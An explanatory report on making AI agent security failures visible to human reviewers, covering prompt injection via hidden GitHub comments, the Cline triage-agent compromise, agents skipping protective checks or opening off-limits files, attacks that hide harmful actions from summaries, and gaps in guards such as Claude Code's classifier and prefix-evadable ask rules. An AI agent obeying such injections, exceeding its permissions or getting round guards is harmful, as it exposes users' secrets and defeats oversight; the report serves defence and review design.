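# Making security failures visible to human reviewers in automated AI pipelines

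## Security failures in AI pipelines and the people who review them

An automated AI pipeline is a chain of software steps in which an AI model reads inputs, chooses actions, carries them out through other programs and passes the results on, while people supervise at a few points. A security failure occurs when a pipeline breaks, or is about to break, a limit on what it may read, change, run or send, or when a check that should enforce such a limit fails. The reviewer is whoever receives the pipeline's warnings and requests for permission and can stop, allow or investigate its actions. A pipeline takes far more actions than a person can watch, and its output often looks normal even after a security failure, so the reviewer depends on the surrounding system to pick out the few events that matter.

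The part of the pipeline that acts is an agent, a language model connected to tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a file editor or an email client. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop of six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's working text, where it influences the next call.

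### An example pipeline

In a hypothetical software team, an AI agent reads bug reports filed by the public, edits the team's code, runs commands to test the edits, and submits the changes. It takes 10,000 actions (individual tool calls) a day, and 10 of them are unsafe. The team lead is the reviewer. The numbers are round to simplify the arithmetic, and the true rate of unsafe actions will vary widely between pipelines.

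The bug reports are the obvious way for an attacker to get in, since anyone can write one. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system serves the attacker. It works because a language model takes in everything as one run of text. Developers use separators to mark off the trusted parts (their own instructions and the user's request) from what the tools return. But as Wang and colleagues explain, the separators are also text, so untrusted material can imitate the trusted parts.

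Whether an instruction is an attack depends on more than its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the agent should treat the sentence as content and not obey it, but if the user told the agent to do whatever the document asks, the user wants it to send the report.

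Such attacks occur outside the laboratory. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for text that the site does not display but that an agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents. One, from July 2026, was in a report to Google's Gemini CLI project about access keys with special characters. A maintainer would see an ordinary bug report, but the project's agents also received an invisible comment. It instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place from which a later step could leak it. Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project's setup first. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models,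 one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

Agents also break rules with no attacker involved. The example agent might hit an authorization error while testing a fix and try to get past it by opening a password file that the team has put off limits. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with AI coding assistants, attributes 141 incidents (25.8%) to agents that did not distinguish sensitive assets from the rest of the task.

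An agent's attempt at a forbidden action is a security failure even when a guard blocks it before it does any damage, because the agent may try another forbidden route. A guard is an automated check, either a set of rules or a model, that inspects content or actions and allows, blocks or escalates them. Escalating a case means sending it to a reviewer instead of deciding it automatically.

AI agents can leak data while doing ordinary work. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public repositories (project folders). Developers had asked coding agents to prove that an interface fix worked. GitHub accepts images for a proposed change only through a browser, and the agents work from a command line, so some of them posted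 their screenshots in public repositories instead. At one manufacturer, the images showed a utility company's billing records. The agent had run on an employee's laptop, outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation, and the security team did not spot the leak.

The harm a failure can do depends on the agent's permissions. In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, set an agent to sort incoming bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands on the machine it ran on, which was far more access than sorting required. The agent's workflow also shared temporary storage with the workflow that published new releases, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could plant files there and reach the publishing credentials. On February 17, 2026 someone used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised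 version of the tool, which installed an extra but harmless program on users' machines. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the intruder reportedly obtained the credential by hijacking the agent in this way.

Finally, guards and other protective steps can fail because they crash or because the agent never runs them. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models on twelve kinds of task, each with a protective step that had to come first, such as scanning a report for sensitive data before uploading it. The 756 trials were split between runs with all services healthy, runs with random faults and runs with faults aimed at the protective service. Even with all services healthy, the agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%). With targeted faults, the share rose to 49.4%. The models differed widely.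 DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs, while GPT-4.1 mini went without it from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The agents also had to call the checks themselves, and a guard they could not skip would do better.

### Why many failures are silent

In 50 runs of that experiment, an agent dropped the protection after a fault. It still finished the task in 39 of them, so a person who looked only at results would have missed most of these failures.

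People usually judge a pipeline by its output, such as whether the bug is gone or the summary reads well, but security failures tend to occur in the side effects. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that tool calls, file operations and network requests can cause harm without leaving a visible trace in the model's final answer. Software tests can also miss security failures, because they check whether code works and may not check whether it is secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 1,030 agent runs across seven agent frameworks and confirms 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests without meeting the security requirements.

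An attacker may aim to complete the user's task correctly while also causing an unauthorised effect. Chang and colleagues call this kind of attack "task preserving". In one publicly documented case, a user asked an agent to deal with a public bug report on GitHub. While resolving the issue, the agent followed instructions in the report to fetch information from private repositories and publish it in a proposed change that anyone could read.

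*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which entrants had to make an agent take a specified harmful action and, in most of the 41 scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, the agent was checking for urgent email, and the attack had to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In all, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to current systems in the field, because the models date from 2025 and entrants could see the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers usually cannot. But the successes show that a compromised agent's account of its own work can read like an honest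 one, so reviewers need evidence from another source.

### Where people come in

A person can review what a pipeline does at three points. An approval prompt comes before an action and pauses the pipeline until a reviewer allows or refuses the action. An alert comes during or after an action and tells a reviewer that a security failure has happened or may have happened. A log is a stored list of events that someone might not read for months, if ever. In the example pipeline, the team lead might get an approval prompt before the agent installs new software and an alert when the agent contacts an unfamiliar address. Every command goes into the log.

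Only the approval prompt can prevent harm outright, but approving all 10,000 daily actions at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. An alert lets the work continue and can limit the damage if somebody reacts in time. Reading a log afterwards can't prevent harm that has already happened, but the log can cover actions that nobody suspected.

Many tools let a user save an approval so that the same prompt does not return, but this can expose secrets. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps saved approvals in a file on the developer's machine. Saving approval for a command can leave a secret in that file, which may later become public. *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in related places such as stored chat transcripts.

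The value of an approval also depends on how carefully the reviewer checked the work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. For example, the agent submits a change with a tidy explanation and passing tests, and the team lead approves it without opening the files. Reviewers miss some unsafe actions even when they do look, and they become less careful as alerts and prompts accumulate, which is called alert fatigue.

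### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose the team installs a guard that inspects every action, blocks the ones it flags and sends the team lead an alert for each. A day's counts might be these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe actions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of unsafe actions that a guard or reviewer stops, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions wrongly flagged, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real security failure, here only 9 of 109, or about 8%.

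That looks like a bad guard, but the low precision comes mostly from the rarity of what it is looking for. In general,

precision = (catch rate × unsafe actions) / (catch rate × unsafe actions + false-alarm rate × safe actions).

If 10 of 10,000 actions are unsafe, a guard that flags 90% of unsafe actions and 1% of safe ones will raise 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 8%. If 100 of the actions are unsafe, the same guard's precision is about 48%. Buyers therefore need some idea of how common unsafe actions are in their own pipelines before they can use a vendor's catch rate and false-alarm rate to estimate what share of alerts will be real.

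If the guard escalates cases instead of blocking them, the number of unsafe actions stopped also depends on the reviewer's catch rate. The guard escalates 9 of the 10 unsafe actions. If the reviewer stops two thirds of those, the guard and reviewer together stop 6 of the 10.

The GitHub search gives a real example of the same pattern. Its automated classifiers labelled 1,019 hidden texts as attacks, and Nakibly and Babo reviewed these by hand and found that 32 were real, a precision of 3%. Another 101 were projects' notes to their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembles an attack. The first classifier had instructions to flag a text when unsure, so some of this imprecision was deliberate. The classifiers still gave 11 real attacks a different label, so the attack label caught 32 of the 43 known attacks, or 74%. The true catch rate may be lower, because nobody knows how many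 attacks the screening missed altogether. Anyone who runs a guard has the same difficulty, because checking the alerts is enough to measure precision, but measuring the catch rate also requires knowing how many unsafe actions went unflagged.

### What every alert must make possible

Every alert must allow a person to act on it immediately and someone else to check that decision later. If the example agent copies an access token at three in the morning, the alert has to reach someone who can cancel the token, and it has to leave a record of what that person saw and did.

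Cline fell short on both counts. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness in its bug-sorting agent on January 1, 2026. By its own account, Cline did not address the report until Khan made it public on February 9, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Fast detection is also of little use until someone with the power to act learns of it. When the intruder published the unauthorised version on February 17, the outside firm StepSecurity's monitoring system detected it 14 minutes later, according to the times in Cline's account and the AI Incident Database, but Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the credential.

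Cline's staff had already tried to revoke the credential after the February 9 disclosure, but they deleted the wrong one. They checked their work on a management page that showed no active credentials, but that page did not list the exposed credential, which still worked. A colleague with a record of which credential had leaked and which one the staff had deleted could have compared the two. Cline now requires staff to test the actual credential after such a change.

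## Deciding what to block, what to escalate and what only to record

A pipeline can block a suspicious action, escalate it to a reviewer, or let it run and record it. Whether to alert someone immediately is a separate decision, because even a blocked action may need an alert. If the example agent tries to send an access token to an unknown address, a block keeps the token safe, but the team lead should still learn that a bug report has probably hijacked the agent.

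### A procedure for choosing

The choice depends on whether the team could undo the action, how much harm it could do, how certain the guard is, and whether a person knows something that the guard doesn't. One workable procedure is:

1. If no legitimate task needs the action, block it with a fixed rule that no approval can override, and alert someone when the agent attempts it.
2. If the team can easily undo the action and the possible harm is small, let it run and record it.
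3. If the guard is confident that a more serious action is unsafe, block it, record the block and let the agent look for another way.
4. If the guard is unsure and a person would know the answer, escalate.
5. If the guard is unsure and a person would know no more than it does, block the action when the harm could be serious or permanent. Otherwise allow it and record it.

For the example pipeline, the results might look like this:

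| Action | Can the team undo it? | Does a person know more than the guard? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project folder | Yes, through version control | Rarely | Allow and record |
| Install a library new to the project | Partly, since its code may run at once | Yes, whether the team wants it | Escalate |
| Delete a colleague's work from the shared server | Sometimes | Yes, whether the colleague still needs it | Escalate |
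| Open the off-limits password file | No, though the team can change the passwords | No | Block and alert |
| Send an access token to an outside address | No, though the team can cancel the token | No | Block and alert |

Everything goes into the record, including blocks and approvals. If nobody would act differently on hearing of an event that day, recording it is enough. For example, a single block on a harmless command only needs to be recorded, but forty such blocks are worth an alert because someone should correct the guard's settings.

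A rough calculation shows when escalating pays. Suppose an action has probability *p* of being unsafe. It costs *H* if it is unsafe and runs, and *B* if it is safe and the guard blocks it. A review costs *R*, and the reviewer's catch rate is *c*. Leaving aside safe actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, the expected costs are:

- allow: *pH*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- escalate: *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*

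Suppose an agent tries to delete a database table. There is a 1% chance that the team still needs the table, and rebuilding it would take 100 hours. A mistaken block would waste an hour, and a review takes three minutes. The team would lose about 60 minutes on average whether it allowed the deletion or blocked it. It would lose about 9 minutes on average if it escalated the deletion to a reviewer who catches 90% of unsafe ones. This advantage depends almost entirely on the share of unsafe deletions the reviewer catches, which few teams have measured.

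It can be hard to judge whether a person has information that the guard lacks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described cases from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. One user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Neither command looks wrong in itself, but the user would have known at once whether it was what they meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its guard had let through, it found that the guard had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had approved the action.

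A person can also have less information than the guard. A team lead has to look up an unfamiliar network address, while a guard can instantly compare it with a list of the company's servers. In such cases, an approval prompt adds delay and has little benefit.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode puts much of this procedure into a product. In manual mode, the tool asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier judges the riskier actions instead. According to Anthropic's current documentation, every tool call goes through the same steps:

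1. The user's and organisation's own rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule forces an approval prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the call run.
2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then run without a check, apart from a few exceptions such as edits to the tool's own settings.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, which is mainly shell commands and network operations.

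The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of safe calls, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage let more dangerous actions through. The share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real dangerous actions that agents had attempted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has since moved to a newer model.

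Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a bug report don't reach it directly. However, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent deletes "job abc123", the classifier may not be able to determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

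A user can lift some blocks by specifically asking for the blocked action. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. The rule is stricter for sending code or secrets to an outside party. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

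A team can also use an ask rule to require a person's approval, for example for every command that starts with "git push", which uploads code. These rules match the wording of a command, so the same push with an extra option before the word "push" does not trigger the rule. A team that relies on this checkpoint therefore needs a script that inspects the whole command.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can permit a retry from a list of blocked actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action.

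The limit of twenty blocks suits a coding session better than a busy pipeline. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the example pipeline's 9,990 safe actions would produce about 40 mistaken blocks a day, enough for a day-long session to reach the limit twice. Mistaken blocks are not independent, because an agent that needs a server missing from the guard's list will try again and be blocked by the same rule. If they were independent, the chance of mistakenly blocking any three safe actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Anthropic advises that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the team's systems. They can also mean that a hijacked agent keeps trying, so a person has to determine the cause.

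There may be nobody to ask during an unattended run. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now it only blocks the action, and the agent keeps working. A team that runs agents overnight therefore has to build its own alert, such as a script that Claude Code runs at each denial.

A separate check scans what the agent reads for prompt injection. When a web page or file looks like an attack, the check adds a warning to the agent's working text to treat the material with suspicion. Anthropic's descriptions of the check don't mention a matching alert to a person. The warning may well protect the current task, but it goes to the agent, which the attack may already have compromised. The team lead would also want to know, even if the agent ignored the attack, because other agents may read the same bug report. A builder can copy these warnings into the record and send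 an alert when a warning names the team's real tools or when the agent then attempts something unusual.

### When the guard gives no answer

Guards crash, time out and hit usage limits. A guard fails open if actions still run while it is unavailable, and fails closed if they stop. Failing closed is safer for harmful or permanent actions, partly because an attacker may cause the outage on purpose, for instance with a bug report too long for the guard to process. Failing open can make sense where stopping would do more damage than a few unchecked actions. For example, blocking an agent that restarts crashed web servers would keep customers offline. A pipeline can also let reversible actions continue while the rest wait.

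Claude Code mostly fails closed, so if the classifier gives no verdict, the action doesn't run. When a conversation is too long for the classifier, an interactive session can show the user an approval prompt instead. In auto mode, a command that would delete a critical location, such as the user's home folder, brings up a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't respond in time.

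Someone has to hear about the outage whether the guard fails open or closed. If it fails open, unsafe actions can run while everything looks normal. If it fails closed, work stops, and users may turn the guard off so they can continue. The earlier experiment on protective steps also showed that agents often carry on without a protection once it becomes unreliable.

An outage in Claude Code's checks can easily escape notice. According to Anthropic's error guide, Claude Code shows a dim line under the tool call to report that the check returned no usable answer, whereas older versions showed a red error. Some of these failures produce no notification and no entry in the list of blocked actions, so a reviewer who reads only that list would miss them. Older versions also gave the agent the same message for some failures as for a real block and counted them towards the limits of three and twenty,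 so a fault in the guard could look like a misbehaving agent. Claude Code now distinguishes these failures from real blocks. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, ten responses in a row without a verdict stop the agent's work and produce a warning, or end an unattended run with an error.

A crashed guard can't report its own crash, so a separate program should count verdicts and raise an alert when they stop. The example pipeline takes about seven actions a minute. If the guard returns no verdicts for five minutes, about 35 actions have either run unchecked or failed to run, and the record should show which.

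### Anthropic's test of reviewers against the guard

Replacing approval prompts with a guard makes sense only if the guard catches more than the people did. Anthropic published a comparison of the two on August 7, 2026, a week before it began making auto mode the default on several plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

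The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Auto mode caught 800 that the testers approved, and they caught 6 that it allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

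If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, they would catch 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If their mistakes were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught only 6. Some of the same commands seem to be difficult for both, so a reviewer may be least effective on the commands that auto mode misses. Anthropic's article does not list the commands, and a few unusual ones could account for much of this overlap.

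Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired. If the vendor did not choose the timing at random, something other than session length could explain some of the drop.

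These catch rates change the earlier calculation about the database table. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of unsafe deletions, escalating loses about 55 minutes on average. At a 5% catch rate, the average loss is 60 minutes, the same as letting the agent go ahead.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, and they lacked the knowledge that makes an owner's review useful. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the hard cases in real work depend on whether the user agreed to the action. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a guard can reach a high catch rate by blocking a lot. The 0.4% figure comes from the separate test in March.

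Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of approval prompts, and it suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because the team lead in the example would approve 99.9% of the 10,000 daily actions if they reviewed them all without mistakes. Users refuse 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single actions, which is better evidence, since it suggests that they do read plans. They may refuse a plan because they dislike the approach, though, so the 39% is a poor measure of how well they spot danger.

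The comparison from real use covers sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, there was harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

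Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more chances to damage a live system, however well people review them. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily than in the other.

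Anthropic was evaluating its own product and chose which results to publish. Even so, the gap in the experiment is very large. A reviewer who did four times as well as the testers would still catch only 54%. There is good evidence that a guard beats routine clicking, but neither comparison tested an owner carefully reviewing a few important actions.

### The case against relying on the guard

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. At that rate, about one of the example pipeline's ten unsafe actions would run every day. A guard that stops most accidents can also still be weak against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts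 would succeed about 69% of the time, although real attempts are not independent and the 11% comes from planted commands rather than attacks.

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% succeeded. But Anthropic also reports an average success rate of 0.09% against its latest models with approval prompts and auto mode both switched off. That is less than one success in 720 attempts, so almost all attacks failed even without auto mode, and the test shows little about what auto mode adds. The firm had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune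 them against the current one.

The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier itself by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then used the missed attacks to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

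Willison asks for more independent confirmation and describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the helper steals data. Later evidence supports some of this caution. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher's test in which malware got into a session under auto mode, and in a few runs the guard then blocked Claude's attempt to shut the malware down. Clean-up often involves the same drastic commands as an attack, so a person needs a way to step in quickly when a guard blocks the clean-up.

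Willison would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a hijacked agent has little to steal or destroy. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Some customers in Vorwerck's account take a similar approach to messages. A manager at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Nobody can unsend these messages, and the sender can judge their effect better than a guard can.

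This advice is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which people missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. It depends on someone who owns the system and sees few prompts reviewing much better than the testers did. That is plausible, but a team should check it on its own reviewers before relying on it.

### Single actions, plans and limits set in advance

People can also decide what to allow before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what it could access, and 14 accepted written policies. Most combined several of these.

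Approving actions one at a time is precise, because the person judges the exact command that will run. But one coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and the survey found that most show only the raw command, with no explanation of the risk. Saved approvals reduce the number of prompts, but each one permanently expands what the agent may do. RTBAS, a research design that requests approval only for high-risk actions, stopped every targeted attack in its own evaluation and made the agent only 2% less useful. None of the 21 systems in the survey had adopted it.

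Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one. The coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and then of the finished change. People reviewing a plan are already thinking about the task, which may help explain why Claude Code users push back on plans so much more often than on individual actions. However, a plan can't cover a prompt injection that the agent encounters partway through. Something still has to check that later actions fit the plan, and Claude Code offers to switch to auto mode when the user approves one.

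Limits set in advance need no human attention while the agent works. A team can confine the agent to one folder or cut off its network access, and the operating system enforces the limit even if the agent is hijacked. Anthropic told users that such confinement reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, a figure repeated in the survey by Wang and colleagues. But teams have to choose limits before they know what the task will need. They tend to set them too wide, or widen them later and forget to narrow them again. The survey traces the Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to a configuration that gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

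A written instruction is weaker than an enforced limit. Several systems in the survey put the policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to obey. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier respects a request such as "don't push", but it rereads the request from the conversation each time. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the classifier stops applying the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

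Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in these decisions, noting that none of the 21 systems relied on an automated check of the user's intent. That count is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic had described a month earlier and which compares risky actions with what the user asked for. Auto mode is now the default for Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The wide use of approval prompts also doesn't show that they catch many problems. Their better argument is that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out which files are confidential or which server a colleague is using, and a more capable model can't recover facts that nobody has given it. This is a good reason to ask people what they want, but not to ask them to inspect every command.

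As guards take over routine approvals, people also need to check the guards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), warns that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. The example team could withhold publishing credentials from its agent, have the team lead approve the plan for each large change, and leave ordinary commands to the guard. The lead would then see prompts only for actions that are hard to undo and depend on something the team knows. The team could use some of the time saved to read a random sample of the actions the guard allowed, since nobody else will look at those.

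## Setting how many alerts reach a reviewer

The example guard sends mostly false alarms because unsafe actions are so rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how strong this effect is for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Suppose a detector flags all 20 of those records and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the rest. It raises 20 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so even with this nearly perfect detector, a third of the alarms are false.

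The base-rate fallacy is judging such a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector far more than the catch rate does. This is also true of the example guard, whose precision is about 8%. A perfect catch rate would raise its precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

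Most guards can lower their false-alarm rate only by catching less. Suppose the team can choose between a sensitive setting and a selective one:

| | Sensitive | Selective |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guard's catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts a day | 109 | 17 |
| Real alerts a day | 9 | 7 |
| Reviewer's catch rate (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Unsafe actions stopped a day | 4.5 | 6.3 |

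The selective guard misses two more unsafe actions a day, which the reviewer never sees. The team still stops more in total because the reviewer catches a much larger share of the rest. But this result depends on the two assumed reviewer catch rates. If the reviewer could catch more than 70% of the real cases among 109 alerts, the sensitive setting would stop more. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which supports the assumption that reviewers catch a smaller share when they get more alerts, but doesn't show how much smaller.

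The reviewer's available time may be enough to determine how many alerts to send. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts take about 18 hours and 17 take just under three. A team lead who has three hours and picks 18 of the 109 at random can expect to see one or two of the nine real ones, however carefully they review them.

### Experience in security operations centres

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and computers for attacks, have had too many alerts for decades. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Target's detection tool raised an alarm about the malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it.

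Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The 99% in their title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. Most of these false positives were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The centre couldn't turn the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

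A more accurate detector would not prevent a benign trigger, because it would still lack the relevant information about the organisation. If the example agent's tests load a dummy password file every night, the guard will keep flagging it until someone marks the file as a dummy. The team should therefore count false alarms by cause before changing the guard's overall sensitivity.

Interviewees also described an incentive to send too many alerts. Companies that monitor other firms' networks pass on anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent if they hold back a real threat. A guard's developer has a similar incentive, because customers will blame the guard if it misses an attack, but may blame their own staff if they overlook the guard's alert among too many others.

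In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a centre that protects a US supercomputing facility. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were related to successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. If the centre's nine staff had divided the alerts among themselves and done nothing but read them for eight hours a day, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alert on the quietest days and 2 seconds on the busiest. In practice, software handled some of the alerts automatically from 2020 on.

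Although there were too many network alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from them, so no amount of filtering would have brought those attacks to anyone's attention. The data come from one research facility with an unusually open network, so the proportion may differ at other centres.

There is less evidence on how alert volume affects people's accuracy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies and defines alert fatigue by three measurable quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false-alarm rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. For the fall in accuracy, it cites analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. It also finds that only a small part of the research on reducing alerts was tested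 in working centres. High volume very plausibly causes people to overlook attacks, but the research doesn't establish how many alerts a day are too many.

### Alarm limits in industrial control rooms

Operators of refineries and power stations do have a number. The two main guides to industrial alarms are EEMUA 191, from an association of engineering companies, and the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets:

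| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 every ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 in ten minutes) | Under 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

An operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant return to normal before taking on the next one, so the average is set at one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Many plants have had far more. The Energy Institute (2011) gives averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. EEMUA has since issued a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

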